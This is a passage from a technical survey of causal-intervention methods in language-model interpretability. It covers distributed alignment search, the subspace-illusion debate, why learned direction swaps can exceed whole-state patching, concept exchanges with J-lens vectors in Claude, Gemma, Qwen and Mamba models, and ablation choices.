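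Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can be consistent with more than one description of a subspace. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace held the identities of the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In the equality network, a similar attempt to separate out an object's identity failed.

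### The Alpaca study

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Their prompts gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount was in the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Trying every possible k would have been too slow, so the researchers trained the number of coordinates along with the rotation. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task:

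| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range itself | 0.72 |

Each score is the highest over all the layers and positions tested. A random rotation gives about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the last two, so the gap between the two pairs is larger than it looks. The successful matches used only 5–10% of the activation's dimensions.

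The transfer tests are stronger evidence than the scores. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Rotations also transferred to prompts that began with irrelevant text and to prompts asking for "True" or "False", scoring 0.83 on both. In a randomly initialized network of the same architecture, training reached at most 0.69, barely above the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common answer. Training could also make this network rank "dog" and "give" above "yes" and "no". The network's score fell to zero on every transfer test.

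The swaps also produced the algorithm's answer up to 71% of the time on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly, a result that is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right output. Alternatively, the trained swap may supply some of the answer itself. The highest score in the table, 0.90, is likewise above Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85.

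### The subspace illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues compare copying the value along one direction from another run with copying the whole activation vector. They used DAS to find where GPT-2 small stores the order of the two names in prompts about Mary and John. In the residual stream after layer 8, copying the value along a single trained direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, on a scale where 100% erases the model's preference and 200% reverses it. Copying the whole vector lowered it by 123.6%. In the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, copying along a trained direction lowered it by 46.7%, while copying all the hidden units raised it by 8%.

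They explain the MLP result as an illusion. A swap along a direction v can change the output only if the two runs differ along v and later computation responds to a change along v. One direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The runs differ along the disconnected part of v but not along the dormant part. Later components of the model would respond only to a change in the dormant part. Swapping along v causes such a change, because the difference in the disconnected part determines how far the activation moves along v, and that move includes the dormant part.

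In their toy example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the output equals the input. The value h₁ is disconnected because it has no weight in the output, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃, which normally carries the input, also gives 5. The first swap is illusory because it leaves h₃ at 1 and changes the output through h₂, which is 0 in both the base and source runs.

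In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 hidden units into a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation can't affect the MLP's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained MLP direction that lies in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A similar test on the residual stream direction reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They accept the residual stream direction as faithful, partly because it is close to the direction that most changes where the name-copying heads attend (cosine similarity 0.78).

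The directions also worked on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain their effect. A direction found after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices had an even stronger effect.

The same pattern appeared in a larger GPT-2 model with directions trained to make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". Swapping values along such a direction is closely related to making a small edit to the MLP's weights, a common way to change a fact in a model. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

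### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the term "illusion" and the evidence for it. They apply the test for an illusion to h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful direction in the toy network. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the part of h₃ that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while swapping with h₃ moves it to 5. h₃ therefore loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion by this test.

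This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the subspace that this part spans, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1. The output is then 5, with no loss. But the illusory direction has the same connected part, up to length, so it also passes, and the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the hidden units makes the directions exchange roles. They argue that this matters less in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

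In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the outcome measure. The trained MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A large percentage drop in the logit difference can mean little when the model is undecided. For example, if one answer's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference drops by roughly 50%. Makelov and colleagues' response to this kind of concern is that several components usually contribute to one signal, and three components with this effect would together change the answer.

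The objection is stronger for the facts experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction might just produce one particular answer. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They would regard a well-supported case of the effect as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That view is reasonable if the question is what the network could do. For what the network normally does, the most relevant measurement is probably the effect of copying the whole MLP activation, which doesn't depend on how anyone splits the direction. Copying it slightly strengthened the original answer.

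### Matching without the linear restriction

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the matrix R by any invertible function φ. They swap coordinates of φ(h) instead of Rh, and then apply the inverse of φ. They prove that for any algorithm and any network, some φ gives a perfect match on swaps between inputs, provided that:

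- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network's layers have enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

If an activation determines the input, it contains everything needed to compute any variable. A sufficiently flexible φ can do that computation itself, and its inverse can return an activation that produces the required output. The match is then largely due to φ.

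Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using prompts like those about Mary and John. The maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their IIA during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. In the equality network, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the variables are easier to edit in the first layer. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

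Testing on new inputs also helps here, since the non-linear maps failed when the test prompts used names absent from training. Still, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be. They also found that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggest that the rotation may be learning the task.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

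Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen without any non-linear map. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the outcome with respect to the activation. To first order, adding a vector v to the activation changes the outcome by w · v. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 adds (d · Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the activation along a full set of orthogonal directions, the pieces (d · Δ)d add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

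Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0), so the source and base runs differ only in the first coordinate:

| Edit | Effect when w = (1, 1) | Effect when w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 | 0 |
| Best single direction | 1.207 | 0.5 |
| Direction at right angles to it | −0.207 | −0.5 |

The direction that maximizes the swap's effect lies halfway between Δ and w. For w = (1, 1), this is d = (0.924, 0.383). Since d · Δ = 0.924, the swap moves the activation by 0.924d = (0.854, 0.354), and the outcome rises by 0.854 + 0.354 ≈ 1.207. Swapping along (1, 0), the direction of the variable itself, raises the outcome by exactly 1, so the direction with the larger effect is less accurate. The excess comes from the shift of 0.354 in the second coordinate, where the two runs don't differ. Also swapping along the direction perpendicular to d would cancel this shift, because it would move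 the activation by (0.146, −0.354).

For w = (0, 1), the first coordinate is disconnected, meaning it doesn't affect the outcome, and the second is dormant, meaning it has the same value in both runs. Patching the whole state therefore leaves the outcome unchanged, but swapping only along (0.707, 0.707) moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5) and raises the outcome by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion.

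For one pair of prompts, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

This maximum is always at least w · Δ, and the two are equal only when w and Δ point the same way. If the angle θ between them is below 90 degrees, the maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole swap. In the toy network with three hidden values, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08, so swapping along the best direction would move the output from 1 to about 9.3 when the source run's output is 5.

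Averaged over many pairs, the effect of swapping along a unit direction d is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. Swapping the whole state has an average effect equal to the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the largest average effect any single direction can have is M's largest eigenvalue. Optimizing d for the largest average effect therefore selects the corresponding eigenvector, whether or not it isolates the variable.

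### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks from six published sources and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first worked at the readout, the last block's output at the final position, where patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect. For each objective, they trained a single direction from the same random starting points. They excluded combinations of task and model with too few prompt pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168.

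| Training objective | Typical effect, as a multiple of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, as in ordinary DAS | 1.64–3.00 |
| Squared error aimed at the total effect | within about 3% of 1 |
| Matching the source run's output distribution | 0.91–1.06 |

Directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. This loss keeps falling until the model is certain of the counterfactual label, and the source run is rarely that certain. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the readout gradient and the mean change in the activation was 79.7 degrees. By the formula above, swapping along a direction can then move the output up to about 3.3 times as far as swapping the whole state. Before any direction was trained, the angle predicted the maximum effect to within 2.1–5.6% for the typical task, except in Gemma-2, which caps its logits.

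Testing on new prompts didn't remove the excess, because a shift that pushes every prompt too far does the same to new ones. A second difference between the prompts might also have reduced the whole-state effect. For example, the agreement prompts in CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, change the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz made versions that changed only the number, and cross-entropy still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

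Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed the distribution-matching objective, arguing that maximizing a label's probability encourages overfitting. Their method, CDAS, makes the same swap as DAS but minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the next-token distributions of the edited run and the source run. The loss therefore rises if the edit pushes the output past the source run's.

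At the readout, the source run's output is the right target because whole-state patching reproduces it. Inside the network, one position usually carries only part of the effect, so training toward the source run's full output can still reward a larger effect than that position carries. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 18,221 sites, each a combination of layer and sentence region, in six smaller models. Ordinary DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, even when they also copied one other region of the same layer. Ordinary DAS still moved the output at 4,300 of these 4,630 sites, and CDAS at 3,720. Most of these effects were small, and the median for ordinary DAS was 4% of the total effect.

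Much of the excess inside the network came from attention. Patching along a trained direction can make later positions attend more to the edited position, even when patching the whole state barely changes that attention. Holding all later attention weights at their base values removed 58% of the summed excess, but only about 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

When the researchers used each site's whole-state effect as the target for the squared error, the trained effects ended up close to it. This is good evidence that the objective controls the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the new direction represents the variable, because many directions can have the same effect. The first-order theory works less well inside the network, where ordinary DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites.

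### The CausalGym ranking

These results change how to interpret CausalGym, which ranks methods for finding a variable in an activation. It scores them by how far their swaps move the log odds between two answers. Its "vanilla" baseline is whole-state patching. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the typical published DAS score is 2.1 to 3.1 times the vanilla score, depending on model size. This counts as an advantage for DAS in the benchmark's ranking.

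The released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat vanilla in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600 comparisons. In a rerun of five model sizes on the affected tasks with corrected code, differences of means and probes scored close to vanilla, and DAS still scored highest.

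CausalGym tested whether DAS had simply found better places to edit by measuring whole-state patching at the regions where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best regions, so practically all of DAS's lead remained when both methods edited the same regions. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score on the real task minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS typically beat whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine models.

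IIA can hide the problem because it counts correct answers and doesn't measure how far the output moved. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases with an excess, DAS and whole-state patching both got every prompt right even though their effects differed.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, both alone and as the amount the site adds when the experimenter also copies one other region of the same layer. Choose the larger on the training prompts, then measure it on the test prompts with a confidence interval.
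2. Divide the learned effect by this whole-state effect. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five edited forward passes per prompt pair and no gradients. For a movie review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", Qwen2.5-0.5B gave these results, with effects as multiples of the total effect:

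| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The whole-state effects rank "sweet" at layer 8 as a more important site than "cherished" at layer 10, but a map of the learned effects alone would reverse that order.

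A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction, because the whole-state effect may include what the site adds in combination with another region. The whole-state effect can also be too low. Tanyel and Ayvaz copy only the last token of each region and combine a region with at most one other, so they could miss information that the model spreads over three or more regions.

The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has a ratio of about 1.14 (140.7% against 123.6%). The excess over 1 is no reason to reject the direction, but accepting it requires other evidence, such as its similarity to the direction that the attention heads read. A ratio near 1 also doesn't show whether the swap produces an activation that the model could reach by itself.

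## Exchanging two concepts inside one activation

A concept exchange edits an activation using a direction for each of two named concepts. The experimenter measures how much of each concept the activation contains, swaps the two amounts and lets the model continue. Unlike an interchange, which copies values from a source run, it doesn't need a second prompt. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this edit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with J-lens vectors as the directions. The same edit turned "8" into "6" on the spider prompt. Published success rates are hard to compare because "swap" now refers to edits of quite different strength.

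### The arithmetic of a swap

Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors of the source concept, which the experimenter wants to replace, and the target concept. The coordinates of the activation h are c = V†h, as before, and the new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. Whatever part of h lies outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 1) has coordinates 2.25 along a = (1, 0) and 1.25 along b = (0.6, 0.8). If a is the source and b the target, the exchange gives

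1.25a + 2.25b = (2.6, 1.8)

The swap leaves the activation's length at √10 because a and b both have length 1. It also changes the inner products with a and b from 3 and 2.6 to 2.6 and 3.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler description of the edit:

h′ = h + (c_a − c_b)(b − a)

The exchange adds a multiple of b − a to the activation, where the multiple is the source coordinate minus the target coordinate. If the target is the stronger concept, this difference is negative and the exchange lowers the target. For example, b is stronger in (2.6, 1.8), so exchanging again reduces its coordinate from 2.25 to 1.25 and returns the activation to (3, 1). Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, point out that exchanging two unit vectors is a reflection, so it doesn't always move the activation towards the target.

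A second exchange undoes the first, which can cause trouble when an experimenter edits a band of layers. The residual stream carries the first swap into the next layer, where a hook that swaps the coordinates again will largely restore the source concept. One remedy is to compute the swapped coordinates from an unedited run and hold the coordinates at those values in every layer of the band. Gurnee and colleagues describe several of their swaps as clamped, which probably means something similar.

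The exchange preserves the activation's length only if the two vectors are equally long, and raw J-lens vectors generally aren't. If b were twice as long, its coordinate in (3, 1) would be 0.625, and the exchange would give (3.325, 3.6), which is 55% longer than the original. This may matter little in practice. In Wang and Reid's tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, an exchange brought the target into the top five answers in 242 of 399 trials with unit vectors and 228 with raw ones.

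Projection transfer is a different edit that also goes by the name of swap. It uses the inner product with the source direction where the exchange uses coordinates:

h′ = h + (h · a)(b − a)

Applied to (3, 1), this gives (1.8, 3.4), which is about 22% longer than the original. This edit moves the activation in the same direction as the exchange does, but three times as far. Gurnee and colleagues define the exchange in their methods but describe one of their examples as a projection transfer, so we can't be certain which edit produced each result.

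Projection transfer goes wrong when h · a is negative. This can happen even if the lens ranks the source concept first, because the ranking only compares a token's inner product with those of other tokens. Take h = (−1, 2), for which h · a = −1. The edit gives (−0.6, 1.2), and the inner product with the target falls from 1 to 0.6. Wang and Reid propose a sign-guarded version:

h′ = h + |h · a|(b − a)

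This gives (−1.4, 2.8) and raises the inner product with the target to 1.4. For unit vectors, the guarded edit increases h · b − h · a by 2|h · a|(1 − a · b), which is never negative. The edit doesn't guarantee that the model's output will change as intended.

The edits compare as follows on (3, 1), where h · a is positive and the sign guard makes no difference:

| Edit | Multiple of b − a | Result | Length | Inner product with a | Inner product with b |
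|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Exchange | 1 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.16 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Exchange, double strength | 2 | (2.2, 2.6) | 3.41 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Projection transfer | 3 | (1.8, 3.4) | 3.85 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Projection transfer, double strength | 6 | (0.6, 5.8) | 5.83 | 0.6 | 5 |

"Double strength" therefore means little without the name of the edit. Here a doubled exchange is still weaker than an ordinary projection transfer.

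### What swaps changed in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their simplest experiment, the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The researchers swapped the model's choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers. Across 14 categories, the swap moved the new item into the top five 88% of the time. This is not very surprising, given how J-lens vectors are defined.

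It is more informative to swap a concept that the model uses without saying it, as with "spider". The study gives three other cases:

- The model had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". After a swap of "fight" for "light", it ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed as well, so the model had used the planned rhyme to choose it.
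- When asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), the model answered 大 ("big"). The researchers swapped the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", and the answer became 长 ("long").
- A prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these between the versions reversed the model's choice in both.

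The researchers also ran a larger test with 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer matching the new concept became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers, which counts against the idea that the vector for "ant" also encodes "6".

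A J-lens vector captures a small but apparently important part of how the model represents a concept. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all intermediates. They split this vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which explained roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors for the concepts' names (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers also held the intermediate's J-lens coordinates at their unedited values.

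Another experiment tested whether different computations use the same vector. It used four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, with four questions for each category. The questions about countries included their capital, language and continent. The researchers applied the same swap, such as France to China, for every question in a category. With 12 ordered pairs for each of the 16 questions, there were 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength.

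The success of a swap depended on how strongly the source concept was present before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by the cosine similarity between the unedited residual stream and the concept's vector. Countries had the highest similarity and were the easiest to swap, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or that its working representation of them may not align with the vectors for number tokens.

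Another possible explanation is that some edits are too small. An exchange adds (c_a − c_b)(b − a) to the activation, so the edit will usually be small if the activation contains little of the source concept, whether or not the model uses that concept. Doubling the strength improved the results, which fits this explanation. Comparing edits of equal size across categories would help distinguish it from the other two.

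Swapping a concept doesn't change the model's output on some tasks, even though they depend on the swapped information. For example, the model continued a Spanish passage in Spanish after a swap to French. Another experiment used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length. When asked for the line length in one passage, the model answered "46", and a swap that mapped every number in the forties to one in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". But when the model continued the passage, the swap didn't change where it broke the lines. The lens showed no numbers during that task, so the model apparently tracks line length in some other way when it only has to write.

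### The layer window

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used much more local swaps in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They changed the activation at a single token and a single layer by

h′ = h − (h · a)a + s|h · a|b

The strength s multiplies only the target. With s = 1 and a positive h · a, this is projection transfer. The prompts gave five solved examples and then a new item, such as "France", for which the model had to name the capital. Swapping "France" for "Japan" at the token "France" should then produce "Tokyo". Whole-state patching from a prompt that names the new item served as a ceiling. With s = 2, the success rates at the best layer were:

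| Task | J-lens swap | Whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 88% |

The best layers for the first two tasks were 20 and 21. At those layers, random edits of the same size succeeded at most 1% of the time, and swaps along logit lens directions succeeded 2% and 16% of the time. The J-lens swaps changed the activation by only 1–5% of its length. When a J-lens swap failed on these two tasks, the model usually kept its original answer.

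The failures on antonyms and translation seem to come from the lens. Patching in the whole activation worked, so the activation contained the word, but the J-lens did not rank the word highly at its own token. At layer 4 it ranked a country first or second among all tokens, but an antonym or translation word only about 200th. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since a name has much the same effect in every context but the effect of a word like "flat" depends on its sense.

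A swap also has to come before later tokens have read the concept. Replacing the activation at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan produced "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but from layer 22 the model answered "Moscow" again. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff. A swap can work only between the layer where the lens first detects the words and the handoff. In a prompt asking for the antonym of "undue", swapping it for "rural" at strength 4 gave "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. Swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" had no such window, because "comfortable" first entered the lens's top five at layer 23, after the handoff.

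This window is much narrower than the range where the lens output is readable, which Barez and colleagues put at roughly 38–92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experimenter who picks a layer because the concept is readable there may therefore edit too late. Patching the whole state at one layer after another takes little compute and can locate the handoff first.

Whether a swap works depends on the position as well as the layer. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the final token. Swapping the state for another at the city token gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. In similar prompts about cities outside the United States, swapping the country gave the new capital in 98% of pairs. At the final token, the same swaps succeeded in at most 8% of pairs for states and 22% for countries.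 On the Dallas prompt, swapping "Texas" for "California" there made the model say "California" instead of "Sacramento". The model apparently worked out the capital from the information at "Dallas", even though "Texas" was also readable at the final token.

Both limits reappear in models that run the same layers several times. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated the 192-trial experiment on Ouro-2.6B, which passes each token through its 48 layers four times. They used projection transfer:

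| Loops edited | Successes out of 192 |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 |
| 2 only | 40 |
| 4 only | 48 |

In the failed trials that edited only loop 2, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had recomputed the original concept from the context. In the failed trials that edited only loop 4, the original answer already ranked first when the edit began, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

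Doubling the strength in all three loops reduced the successes from 73 to 14, whereas doubling it had helped in Claude. The models differ in many ways, but the edits also differ, and doubling a projection transfer can change an activation far more than doubling an exchange.

Ouro showed the same differences between categories. Out of 48 trials each, swaps succeeded in 33 for countries, 24 for animals, 16 for months and none for numbers. The vectors for two months had an average cosine of 0.67, compared with 0.36 for two countries. Because the effect of a projection transfer scales with 1 − a · b, a transfer of the same strength shifts the balance between two months only about half as much as between two countries. Some of the gap between categories may therefore reflect how similar the vectors are.

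### Concepts with more than one token

A phrase such as "black hole" has no J-lens vector to swap. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent the concept "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but the lens can show only "black", which would fit "black coffee" equally well. Averaging the two tokens' vectors doesn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

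Gong and colleagues instead obtain a vector by running the model on the phrase. They insert the phrase into a fixed prompt as the concept to remember, followed by a sentence stating that the capital of France is Paris. They record the activations in that final sentence, subtract the usual activation at each position and take a weighted average. To use the resulting vector at another layer, they look for a vector at that layer whose effect through the J-lens is as close as possible to the original's, with a penalty on the new vector's length.

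This method was tested on 500 words that have a J-lens vector. Each word was split into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", and the derived vector was compared with all 500 J-lens vectors. The right word ranked first in 98.0–99.8% of cases across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Averaging the vectors of the two tokens ranked it first in at most 66.8% of cases. Swapping the derived vectors of two phrases shifted the models' answers towards those that fit the new phrase, so the limit to single tokens comes from the standard J-lens, not from concept exchange in general.

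### Two replications on Qwen

Two groups have repeated parts of the Claude experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Using projection transfer, Wang and Reid got results close to the originals. In the test with many questions about one concept, 80 of 192 swaps succeeded, compared with 76 in the Claude experiment. On two-step questions, 47 of 90 swaps succeeded, even though the unedited model answered only 57 of the 90 questions correctly. When the model had to name an item from a category, the target reached the top five in 69% of trials.

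In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Nanda (2026) reports more mixed results from a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted their lens on 25 prompts, compared with 1,000 in the original, and measured how much a swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. The multilingual and typo experiments replicated. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate, which Nanda says could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

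The two-step questions matter most for interpreting swaps. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda and colleagues suspect that their questions were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in a simple way. Swapping France for another country could then also partly swap Paris for that country's capital.

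The two replications are compatible. Wang and Reid counted how often the new answer appeared but did not compare this with swapping the answer itself. Their 47 successes could include cases in which swapping the intermediate concept also swapped the answer directly. Nanda still finds the main claims of the Anthropic study convincing, partly because its intermediate swaps worked at layers where answer swaps did not.

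### When the model says the concept itself

A swap on a two-step question can also fail because the model outputs the new concept instead of using it to find the answer. In their study of Mamba models, which replace attention with a recurrent state (a memory updated at each token), Wang and Reid edited "Einstein" to "Newton" in a question about a first name. The right answer would have been "Isaac", but with the sign-guarded edit all four recurrent models output "Newton". The study edited both the recurrent state and the residual stream. It also included Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention, and Pythia, an ordinary transformer with no recurrent state.

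The guarded edit looked very successful when the model only had to name an item from a category. On Nemotron, the target reached the top five in all 621 trials, compared with 130 for the exchange. On Pythia, it did so in 298 of 399 trials, compared with 242 for the exchange. However, plain projection transfer succeeded in all 399 Pythia trials, so the guard does not always improve the result. It made the largest difference in Mamba-2, where successes rose from 47 to 333 out of 335.

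On 90 two-step questions, the picture was different. In each cell below, the first number counts trials in which the model gave the requested answer, and the second counts those in which it said the new concept itself:

| Model | Exchange | Projection transfer | Sign-guarded transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 5 / 3 | 9 / 34 | 2 / 72 |
| Mamba-1 | 6 / 1 | 11 / 12 | 4 / 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 7 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 37 |
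| Mamba-3 | 6 / 2 | 14 / 21 | 0 / 74 |
| Nemotron | 15 / 1 | 31 / 5 | 1 / 73 |

All these success rates are low, partly because the models are weak at the task. Without any edit, they answered between 19 and 49 of the 90 questions correctly. Most failed exchanges left the first token of the answer unchanged, which suggests that the edit was too weak. The guarded edit was strong enough to change the output, but it usually produced the wrong kind of answer.

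Wang and Reid did not match the edits in size, and they do not settle the cause. Two design choices may have contributed. They edited every position in the prompt, including the last, where a swap in Gemma also made the model say "California" instead of "Sacramento". They also edited every layer in a band, which covered 33 layers in Mamba-2's residual stream. If each hook applied the exchange to the activation left by earlier edits, successive exchanges would have partly cancelled, while guarded edits would have added up.

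Editing fewer parts of the model sometimes worked better. In Mamba-3, the guarded edit gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials when Wang and Reid applied it only to the recurrent state, and in none when they also edited the residual stream. In one trial, they changed "elephant" to "snake", and the requested answer was "tongue". The model said "tongue" when they edited only the recurrent state and "snake" when they edited both. A score that measures only whether the output moved towards the new concept would rate the second result at least as highly as the first, so swap experiments should separately count answers that merely name the new concept.

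## Ablating the top-k coordinates

An ablation removes one coordinate, or the k coordinates that rank highest by some measure, to test what the model can no longer do without them. A concept exchange also inserts another concept, so its effect can come from either the removal or the insertion. The phrase "we ablated the top ten directions" doesn't specify what replaced the coordinates, how the experimenter ranked them, or how the experimenter handled overlap between directions, and each of these can change the result.

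### What replaces a removed coordinate

A coordinate always has some value, so an experimenter can only remove it by substituting another:

| Replacement | Question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the coordinate contributes nothing? | Zero may be far from the coordinate's normal values |
| Mean over a set of prompts | What if the coordinate no longer distinguishes this prompt from the others? | The mean depends on the set, and may itself be an unusual value |
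| Value from another prompt | What if the coordinate carries information about a different input? | The edit also adds wrong information, and its effect varies with the other prompt |
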